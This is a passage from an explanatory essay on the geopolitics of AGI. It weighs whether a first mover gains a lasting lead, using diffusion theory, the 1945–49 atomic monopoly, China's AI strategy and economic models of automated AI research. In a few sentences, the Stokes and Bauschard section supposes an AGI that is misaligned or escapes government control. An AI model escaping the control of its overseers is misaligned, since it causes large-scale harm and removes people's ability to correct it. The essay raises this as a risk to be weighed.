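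Anthropic is not alone in having a financial stake in this argument. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. OpenAI's Sam Altman sought billions of dollars from the US government in 2017, warning intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", but one official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

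Other companies profit from the opposite view. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, calls the export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. These interests are a good reason to check the companies' figures and forecasts closely, but they don't make the argument for dominance wrong. Bostrom and Kokotajlo made that argument before anyone stood to make much money from it.

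## The case that a first lead would fade or bring little power

Some political scientists doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain much by being first. One reason is that technologies such as electricity have made countries powerful by spreading through whole economies, so an inventor can lose to a rival that adopts the invention more widely. Another is that a country would still have to turn AGI into goods, weapons and influence, a difficulty that would remain even if no rival built AGI.

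### Why adoption can matter more than invention

Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University studies how industrial revolutions changed the ranking of the great powers. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These keep improving, come to be used in most industries, and become more valuable as people invent things that complement them.

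Electricity took a long time to raise American productivity because engineers first had to develop complementary technology such as steam turbines, as Ding explained in South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026). When a technology depends on other inventions in this way, rivals have decades to overtake the country that invented it first.

In one of his cases, Ding argues that the United States overtook Britain before the First World War because of machine tools, which could cut metal so precisely that parts became interchangeable. American firms carried these methods from gunmaking to sewing machines, farm equipment and bicycles. To do this, they needed many competent mechanical engineers more than a few brilliant scientists, and American technical schools and engineering associations helped to supply them. The standard theory is that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing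 industry. By that measure Germany should have done best, since its firms led the world in synthetic dyes and other new chemicals, and European laboratories did most of the leading science.

Britain had risen in a similar way a century earlier. Drezner's (2025) review of the book summarises Ding's argument that British associations supported a large class of engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, so mechanisation spread quickly. Ding's last case is Japan, which dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, where more industries used computers effectively.

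Three cases are a small sample, and the British one doesn't distinguish well between the two theories, because Britain led in both invention and adoption. The American and Japanese cases are better evidence because they show that a country can lead in science, or in the most exciting new industry, and still lose to one with a larger number of ordinary engineers.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) extends the theory to armed forces. Electricity changed war through a wide range of uses, including communications, and the changes came late. Many depended on gains in civilian industry, so militaries backed by a strong electrical industry benefited most. Ding and Dafoe think AI could plausibly change war in the same way. If so, a country with the best model but few firms able to use it might end up with a weaker military than its rival.

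Ding therefore thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong contest. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he contrasts a sprint to AGI, which its believers expect to end within a few years, with a "diffusion marathon" to spread AI through the economy. The marathon would last decades and has no obvious end. To judge which country was ahead, he would look less at OpenAI or DeepSeek than at small businesses in Iowa or in Qinghai, an inland Chinese province.

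### Where AGI might break the pattern

The main reply to Ding is that past technologies did not do their own research and development. A dynamo could not design a steam turbine or train an electrician, but an AGI that was good at engineering might do both. It could also do the engineering work at small firms that have been unable to hire an engineer. In Ding's theory, the country with the broadest base of engineering skill wins, and AGI could let a country broaden that base by running more chips.

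This is a serious problem for the theory, but it doesn't restore the first country's advantage. If the leader sells its AGI abroad, foreign firms get the extra engineers too. If it keeps the AGI at home, it leaves foreign customers to its rivals. Either way, someone still has to rebuild factories, string power lines and obtain permits, and a country that does those things quickly could gain more from a slightly worse AI than the leader does from its own.

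A second version of the reply is that copying would be too slow to close the gap. A reader's comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay about economic growth after AGI, points out that leaks, spying and imitation happen at an ordinary human pace. Suppose engineers need a year to reverse-engineer a foreign product and produce their own version. If AI lets the leader advance at 100 times the normal speed, the leader makes a century of ordinary progress in that year. To cut the gap back to one year of ordinary progress, the follower would also have to copy 100 times faster, in less than four days.

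The follower's own AI might speed up the copying, though perhaps not the building of a chip factory. The theft that Aschenbrenner fears would let the follower skip the work altogether.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, the essay that drew the comment, considers whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. If it could, it would do so through widespread adoption. Ding's theory would then be right that adoption matters, but the first country to build AGI might also adopt it fastest.

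### Turning capability into power

Jacob Stokes makes the second argument in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI exists or is about to, and considers what the United States and China could do with it. He defines AGI as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, so a system can qualify without being able to improve itself.

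Stokes concludes that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The AGI would have to do particular valuable tasks at a better price than the alternatives. An AGI that can schedule ships in a port adds little if ordinary software does it almost as well for a hundredth of the cost. He thinks that in some cases a country might find no workable way to turn the capability into power.

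He proposes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

1. It could raise economic growth and productive capacity.
2. It could give one country more influence over the information people see around the world.
3. It could provide new military capabilities.
4. It could cause large-scale harm because it is misaligned or escapes control.
5. It could have political effects at home and abroad.

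Stokes stresses that all five have limits, and other writers' work helps show some of them. The delays that Ding describes can slow growth. Influence over information depends on access, and China already blocks many foreign services. On military power, Bauschard argues that a lead matters only if it gives one side a specific ability that the other cannot counter. A higher place on a general leaderboard would not be enough, but China would have a real advantage if its AI could break into American weapons systems and American AI could neither detect the attack nor repair the damage.

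Losing control of AGI could leave the first country worse off than its rival. Bauschard sees a contradiction in the race argument, because its supporters expect AI to become so powerful that factories, energy and alliances hardly matter, yet assume that a government will still be able to give it orders. Smaller failures could also cancel much of the gain. RAND (2026) argues that AI's value to a country depends on how much benefit is left after accidents, misuse and social disruption, so the country that deploys AGI fastest may not benefit most.

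The state also has to be able to use what its companies build. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal, who directs the technology programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, while Washington spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. In early 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. Segal thinks China's firmer control over its companies is an advantage. He also warns that overreach by Washington could slow innovation and make other countries trust American AI less.

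Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, reaches a similar conclusion. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which he wrote with Mitre, describes at least five races. The first is to innovate. In the next three, countries compete to bring AI into their armed forces and security agencies, to bring it into their economies without too much disruption, and to shape the AI systems that the rest of the world uses. The fifth is a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut corners to go faster. A country could win the first race and lose the others. But the races are connected, and an AGI that could do most cognitive work would help a country in several of them.

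Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The race claim depends on the third phase. If that phase lasts six months and the leader needs three years to build factories for its new weapons, the rival will have AGI before the weapons exist. If it lasts ten years, a slow conversion of AGI into power matters much less. The argument from slow conversion is therefore strongest when followers catch up quickly, although it doesn't require them to.

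The phases may also be hard to tell apart, because a government might not know when its rival, or even one of its own companies, had reached AGI. Stokes still takes being first seriously. He advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, and to rehearse when it might intervene to stop China from getting it.

### The American atomic monopoly

Sceptics often compare AGI with the atomic bomb. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949, so those years are a test of how much a country gains from a monopoly on a powerful technology.

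The United States gained a lot from its nuclear monopoly. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much. It also let the United States send most of its soldiers home and still offer Western Europe some protection against the much larger Soviet army.

The American monopoly on atomic weapons did not let the United States dictate terms. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a signal, but he supplied the city by flying in food and coal, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade the following May.

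Part of the trouble was turning the lead into usable power. The United States had only 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, none of them assembled, and few aircraft that could carry them. The bomb was also poorly suited to smaller disputes because its only use was mass killing. It was hard to convince anyone that Washington would destroy Soviet cities over a dispute about roads and railways.

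The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than officials expected. Soviet scientists, helped by spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, copied the American plutonium bomb. The CIA had thought a Soviet bomb was most likely to come in 1953, and American officials learned of the test only when an aircraft picked up radioactive dust. The United States then kept more warheads than the Soviet Union until the late 1970s, but neither the short monopoly nor the long lead brought it domination.

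Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AGI would be a changing set of systems that competitors can and will replicate, and that no single threshold makes a country all-powerful. A January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. It argues that unless the advantage is immediately decisive, the United States may be no more able to keep a monopoly than it was with the atomic bomb.

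The comparison with the atomic bomb has two weaknesses. First, an atomic bomb could not design a better bomb, run a factory or break into a computer network, whereas a country could use AGI every day without starting a war. Second, if AI sped up progress as much as Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner expect, a four-year monopoly would be worth decades of progress at the earlier pace. A country that reached AGI four years late might then face weapons it didn't understand, whereas the Soviet Union in 1949 faced weapons much like the ones it had copied.

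Another Lowy Institute article, on why deterrence can't stop an AGI arms race, goes much further and puts the winner's period of monopoly at "near infinity". That would follow only if the leader could stay ahead of every follower indefinitely or stop them by force, and the nuclear record supports neither. The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is good evidence that possessing a frightening technology does not make other countries obey, but it is little guide to how long a lead in AGI would last.

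### What China is trying to build

The race claim also assumes that both countries want AGI. Many China specialists think Beijing cares more about using AI than about building the most capable system. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, an idea the investor Kai-Fu Lee popularised in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*.

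Much of what China does fits this view. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) reports that China has quickly put AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals, and may already be years ahead in deployment. Its laboratories have also worked hard to make AI cheap. In April 2026, Kyle Chan described to a House committee models that use only part of their network for each piece of text, as well as new designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot that need much less computing to handle long documents. Many of China's models have downloadable weights, so firms anywhere can run them.

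Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, found little public evidence that the Chinese state saw an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat. China was building fewer AI data centres than the United States, and many of China's were reportedly unused.

But the same facts also fit a country that wants AGI and lacks enough chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to constraints on the industry as well as to government policy. A laboratory that can't buy enough chips has to make its models efficient whatever its goal, and that efficiency would help it reach AGI with the chips it has.

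China's interest in robots also doesn't prove that it isn't pursuing AGI. American Affairs describes a Chinese school of thought, "embodied AI", whose proponents believe machines will become generally intelligent by learning from the physical world through robots and self-driving cars. Some people building robots therefore think their approach is more likely to lead to AGI than that of the companies building chatbots. China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan mentions embodied AI.

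Webster calls DeepSeek an important exception to the Chinese pattern because it openly pursues AGI. He adds that other Chinese technologists who expect AGI have little incentive to say so, since the Communist Party sees it as a possible source of political instability. Their silence is therefore weak evidence about what they believe. The China scholar Julian Gewirtz has warned that Beijing may be secretly committed to reaching AGI first. That is possible, but a lack of public evidence is not evidence of a secret programme.

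Stokes's judgment seems the most reasonable. He describes China's approach as a messy mixture in which AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley.

China may also not be as good at adoption as the Stimson Center believes. In a 2023 paper, Ding found that China looked far from being a science and technology superpower once he measured how widely it used innovations as well as how many it produced. China has deployed a lot of AI since then, but if Ding is right about both history and China, the United States could lose the race to AGI and still lead in the long run.

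### A strategy for eight possible worlds

Ding's example of someone who saw AI as a sprint was Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who had spoken of AGI with "God-like powers". Sullivan has since helped to write a more cautious analysis. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the right strategy depends on three things nobody knows:

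- whether AI will advance to superintelligence, which they define as capable of recursive self-improvement, or reach a plateau while still uneven in its abilities
- whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough
- whether China is really racing to the frontier

Two possible answers to each make eight worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | Is China racing? | What an American lead would be worth |
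|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Possibly a lasting advantage, but China could get there first |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | No | A period as the only AI superpower, perhaps not permanent |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Perhaps short-lived, though falling behind even briefly would be dangerous |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | No | A brief window alone at the top |
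| 5 | Plateau | Hard | Yes | Useful, in a long contest over both innovation and adoption |
| 6 | Plateau | Hard | No | A comfortable lead, with time to make AI safe and useful |
| 7 | Plateau | Easy | Yes | Little, unless American firms also bring products to market faster |
| 8 | Plateau | Easy | No | Little, since the contest would be over adoption, as with 5G mobile networks |

The claim that the first country would stay ahead permanently applies mainly to the first two worlds. Even there, Sullivan and Feldman do not assume that a lead would reinforce itself until nobody could catch up. They treat that as the extreme case.

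The worlds call for very different policies. In the first, the United States might need a new Manhattan Project, with strict secrecy and the tightest export controls it could enforce. In the seventh, secrecy would achieve little, and Washington might do better to give away safe versions of its models so that other countries would not depend on Chinese ones. Sullivan and Feldman advise the government to choose the world it thinks most likely, prefer policies that also work in others, and watch for signs that it has guessed wrong.

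The scheme is useful because it exposes assumptions that people usually leave unstated. Anyone who wants a crash programme to build AGI has to assume particular answers to at least the first two questions. But the answers depend on one another, as Sullivan and Feldman partly acknowledge. They expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, which would turn the second world into the first. How hard it is to catch up may also depend on whether AI does the research, since that could speed up the leader, those copying it, or both.

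The first question also leaves out an AGI that improves only slowly. In this scheme it would belong with the plateau, where adoption matters more and being first matters less.

Segal also thinks the outcome depends on how AI develops. He thinks superintelligence would transform geopolitics but is not certain to arrive. If frontier AI keeps demanding enormous amounts of money, energy and computing power, and also learns to improve itself rapidly, he expects the AI powers to pull so far ahead that middle powers such as India, Japan and the members of the European Union can never catch up. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%. Self-improving AI could therefore leave most of the world permanently behind without settling whether the United States or China came out ahead.

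## Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating

Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds differ first in whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off. That depends largely on what happens once AI does most AI research. GovAI describes a feedback loop in which better AI in effect gives a company more researchers to build the next AI. The chip industry has a similar loop, since better chips run better chip-design tools, yet it has needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace. Progress in AI would keep accelerating only if each round of improvement sped up research more than the rising difficulty of finding new ideas slowed it down.

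### The condition for acceleration

Most recent work on this question starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips. Two numbers then determine whether progress speeds up:

- λ (lambda) is how much better AI adds to research. If λ is 1, doubling the software level doubles the research output, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. λ is lower if the extra researchers duplicate each other's work.
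- β (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a research team of fixed size improves the software half as fast, in percentage terms, each time the software level doubles.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how the two combine. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, the research workforce grows in proportion to *A*. That raises the growth rate by a factor of *A*^λ, while harder ideas lower it by a factor of *A*^β:

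growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ − β)

The constant *k* includes everything that stays fixed, such as the number of chips. Each time the software level doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, and every doubling takes the same time if they are equal.

The table works through one case on each side of the line, assuming that the first doubling takes a year.

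| | Ideas get harder slowly | Ideas get harder quickly |
|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 1.5 |
| Each doubling takes | 0.71 times as long as the last | 1.41 times as long as the last |
| First five doublings, in months | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 |
| Time for ten doublings, a thousandfold gain | 40 months | 75 years |

Even if β is 1.5, automation could bring a large gain. Suppose software has been doubling every year, and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. With λ at 1, the first doubling would take a little over a month. The pace would then slow, but it wouldn't return to one doubling a year until the software was 100 times better, about 26 months after automation. At the old pace, that gain would have taken more than six years. So the first country to automate AI research could gain several years of progress even if the acceleration didn't sustain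 itself.

### Why acceleration cannot run forever

When β is 0.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. Software can't become infinitely good, so the formula must stop being accurate before then, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field disagrees. He expects improvement to level off eventually as the software approaches some practical or theoretical limit, though that limit could be many orders of magnitude above today's level.

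A second obstacle is what Ord calls the generation time, which is how long people or AIs need to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work on the next improvement. This could take months, but under the formula the twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours.

If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, the software can't become infinitely good by a fixed date, however much each generation improves. But growth can still keep accelerating. If each generation takes six months, and the first four make the software 2, 4, 16 and 256 times better in turn, it would be more than 32,000 times better after two years. Ord thinks that growth of this kind, faster than exponential but never infinite, is the default if the feedback is strong enough. Even with a minimum generation time, then, the software could improve enough to transform a contest between countries.

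### The economics of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend the simple model to include the other things AI research needs. Because people use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, these nine economists define narrower terms:

- *R&D automatability* means that AI can make technological improvements by itself that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost.
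- *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute.
- *Intelligence explosion* means that AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time. This is much stricter than the usual meaning, and by Ord's argument it will probably never happen.

The strength of feedback can be measured with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and progress accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

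For example, suppose algorithms that are 1% more efficient make AI 2% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable finds improvements 0.3% faster. The strength of this loop is 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. Existing algorithms also directly affect how easy the next improvement is to find. If that adds 0.2, the total is 0.8 and progress slows. If AI that is 1% more capable found improvements 0.5% faster instead, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate. In the simple model, the direct effect is 1 − β and the loop through AI researchers is λ, so the total is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

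Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this condition. AI could do all the research and progress could still slow down, because ideas might get harder to find faster than the AI got better at finding them. Good's argument that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that design better machines leaves out this possibility. AI could also meet the condition while people still did part of the work.

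Cunningham and colleagues also describe growth spurts that die out. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them, then even eliminating that process's compute would only halve the total. AI might also be improving something that has limited room to improve. For example, if software uses chips at 50% of their potential, its efficiency can at most double.

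The acceleration could also be too narrow to matter much outside the laboratory. AI might become very good at tuning the code that trains models, where changes are easy to check, but improve slowly at messier work. A country might then have rapidly improving algorithms without a rapidly growing economy.

### A loose calibration

Cunningham and colleagues then check whether present AI meets their condition, which requires three numbers to have a product greater than 1:

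1. The return to research. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the staff and chips devoted to research have also grown about threefold. They therefore set the return at 1.
2. The effect of better algorithms on capability. They estimate this at 6.5, which means that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
3. The effect of capability on research. They have almost no evidence for this, so they work out how large it would have to be. The answer is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

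Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. The staff probably overestimated, so the true gain per point may be even lower, but Cunningham and colleagues believe it has been rising.

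The conclusion depends heavily on the first number. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so the 9% figure would exceed it. In a note for METR, two of the nine economists call their calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

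### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different route. His measure works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is how many people each infected person infects:

*R* = χ × *a* / σ

Here *a* is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of later research, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and the other steps of building a new system. σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder. If *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1, then *R* is 1.5, and each small gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If human reviewers couldn't keep up and only a quarter of the benefit survived, *R* would fall to 0.75 and each gain would be smaller than the last.

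When all three quantities are constant and there is no delay, χ*a* equals λ and σ equals β, so the two worked cases have reproduction numbers of 2 and 0.67. Burtsev's version adds the delay. With an *R* of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, extra gains could grow by at most half every six months, however many chips the laboratory had. More chips would make research faster, but in his basic model they wouldn't change *R*. Fast progress is therefore not proof that AI is accelerating itself, and a laboratory could pass the threshold before anyone noticed a change of pace.

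Burtsev assumes that a single number can describe research capability and that the conditions change slowly. He also expects research to get harder as a given approach nears its limit, which would push *R* back below 1 until somebody found a new approach. His numerical scenarios are illustrations, so they don't show whether any real laboratory has passed the threshold.

He also considers laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 on their own, and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined *R* is 1.1. AI progress could then sustain itself even though neither laboratory could sustain it alone, which would make it harder for either to get far ahead of the other.

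### Adding chips and the wider economy

The analysis so far assumes a fixed number of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that assumption in two ways. Research in one industry can make research in others more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

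They ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When they assumed that AI did all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reached a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. Ord's limits apply here too, so the result is best read as a very large acceleration. No laboratory has yet fully automated software research, as the simulation assumes. The result can still hold if there are tasks that AI can't yet do, provided AI takes them over quickly enough.

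The research group Forethought estimates a chance of about 50% that better software alone could sustain acceleration, about 65% for AI that designs better chips, and about 80% for AI that helps to produce more chips. These estimates are judgments rather than measurements. In their review of the economics, Trammell and Korinek also put more weight on production, finding that machines able to make more machines would greatly raise economic growth, while machines that only did research might not.

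The loops through chips and the economy are slower than the software loop because new chip factories and power plants take time to build. Public opposition can slow them further. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A country that relied on these loops might need years to benefit much from them, whereas the software loop could in principle work within months.

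### More researchers or better ones

In the simple model, better software mainly increases the number of automated researchers. Ord considers this assumption cautious because AI could also make itself more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks the assumption makes acceleration look too easy. He writes that if numbers can always replace talent, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

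Tadepalli, of GovAI, separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much research AI gets out of each chip on the tasks it can already do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Both have to improve quickly enough for research to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the research as a whole, while improving capability alone means AI has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

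He tests each kind with a ratio that must be greater than 1:

- For efficiency, the ratio is 1.07. Each doubling of the total research effort to date has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the 2 it needs.
- For capability, the ratio is 3.45. This comes from METR's time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can finish half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people, and he credits software with a little under half of the trend.

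He then ran 200,000 simulations with varying plausible inputs, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The most useful result is that acceleration depended heavily on how fast efficiency grew. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

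The 60% figure is shaky because it comes from 96 test tasks, and real AI research may contain more long projects. But the capability ratio could fall by two-thirds and still pass. The efficiency ratio has almost no margin, and earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill don't settle it. Tadepalli compares them with his own:

| Estimate | Evidence | Central figure | Range |
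|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Progress in several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

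In the simple model, this ratio is λ divided by β. Most of the central estimates are above 1, which would imply acceleration, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. All six estimates also rely on data from years when people did nearly all the research.

### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

The main objection to a software-only acceleration is that AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. A laboratory might have a million brilliant AI researchers that spend most of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli's model omits this constraint, so his 49% is probably too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

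*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how easily researchers can replace compute with thought, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is greater than 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce compute, for example through better-designed experiments or small tests that predict the results of large ones. The condition for acceleration is then still λ > β.

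If the elasticity is less than 1, extra thinking eventually achieves almost nothing without more compute. Acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If ideas did get easier to find in this way, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the need for compute weakens the feedback loop but doesn't stop it. For example, if compute and thought mattered equally, λ would count for half as much, and the case with λ at 1 and β at 0.5 would produce steady growth instead of acceleration.

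To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Not every company existed throughout, so they had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They examined how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A large shift towards compute would suggest that compute and employees are good substitutes.

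Two versions of the model produced opposite results. In the version based on raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so thought could easily replace compute. In the version based on how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, the elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thought can't replace experiments at all. The results differ because each unit of computing became much cheaper, while a full-sized experiment became more expensive as models grew.

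Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right, and their data can't be used to tell. Based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. If the true ratio was different but constant, this would affect their results little, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second estimate is especially vulnerable, because using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of full-sized experiments never changed. Their headcounts also mix researchers with other staff, and they estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

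Later work makes the compute problem look more serious but does not resolve it. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They cite a study by Gundlach and colleagues, in which algorithms for the initial training of models improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best ideas work only in very large models, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could run out of usable improvements even if its AI researchers were brilliant. But human researchers may have found ideas that suit large models because they expected more chips every year, and AI researchers with a fixed supply might look for different ideas.

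Thinking and experiments also compete for the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how agents were changing its own work, describes what happened in August when new security rules restricted the use of its Astra model. The number of chips working on that class of model in one part of its training research fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for them, as one would expect if compute were scarce, but this doesn't show how much faster research would go with more compute.

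### What the laboratories have measured

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Until June, its agents worked fewer total hours than the people in its research organisation, but by mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

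The agents still needed a person to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. They did very little high-level planning, and people set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from about $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

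Anthropic published its own figures in *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark. Cunningham and colleagues recount that the code each Anthropic engineer added to the company's software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Favaro and Clark also compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. This comparison is more informative than the amount of code because choosing what to try next is one of the skills that AI researchers most often say machines lack.

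### Why these figures do not measure λ or β

To measure λ, a laboratory would have to keep its staff and chips the same and find out how much faster its models improved because its AI was better. The published figures don't isolate that effect. For example, OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company notes that its compute supply had also grown significantly.

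Most of the figures also measure activity or success at individual tasks, rather than progress. When agents go from completing 23% of tasks to 46%, research doesn't necessarily go twice as fast, because the hardest remaining tasks may limit its speed. OpenAI expects the least automatable work to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code, but staff estimated that Claude made them only about four times as productive, and that estimate was probably too high. The success rate can also change because researchers give the agents different tasks.

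Measuring β requires a record of how much research effort each successive improvement took. Outsiders can't compile this record for current models because companies have published little about training compute since 2024 and almost nothing about how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI. Anthropic has sorted its research on models into 378 types of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but Tadepalli couldn't use the results because the company published only totals.

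Historical data can give the ratio of λ to β, as in Tadepalli's table, but the ratio alone doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the ratio is still 2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long. Progress accelerates in both cases, but much more gradually in the second, which would give a government far more time to respond.

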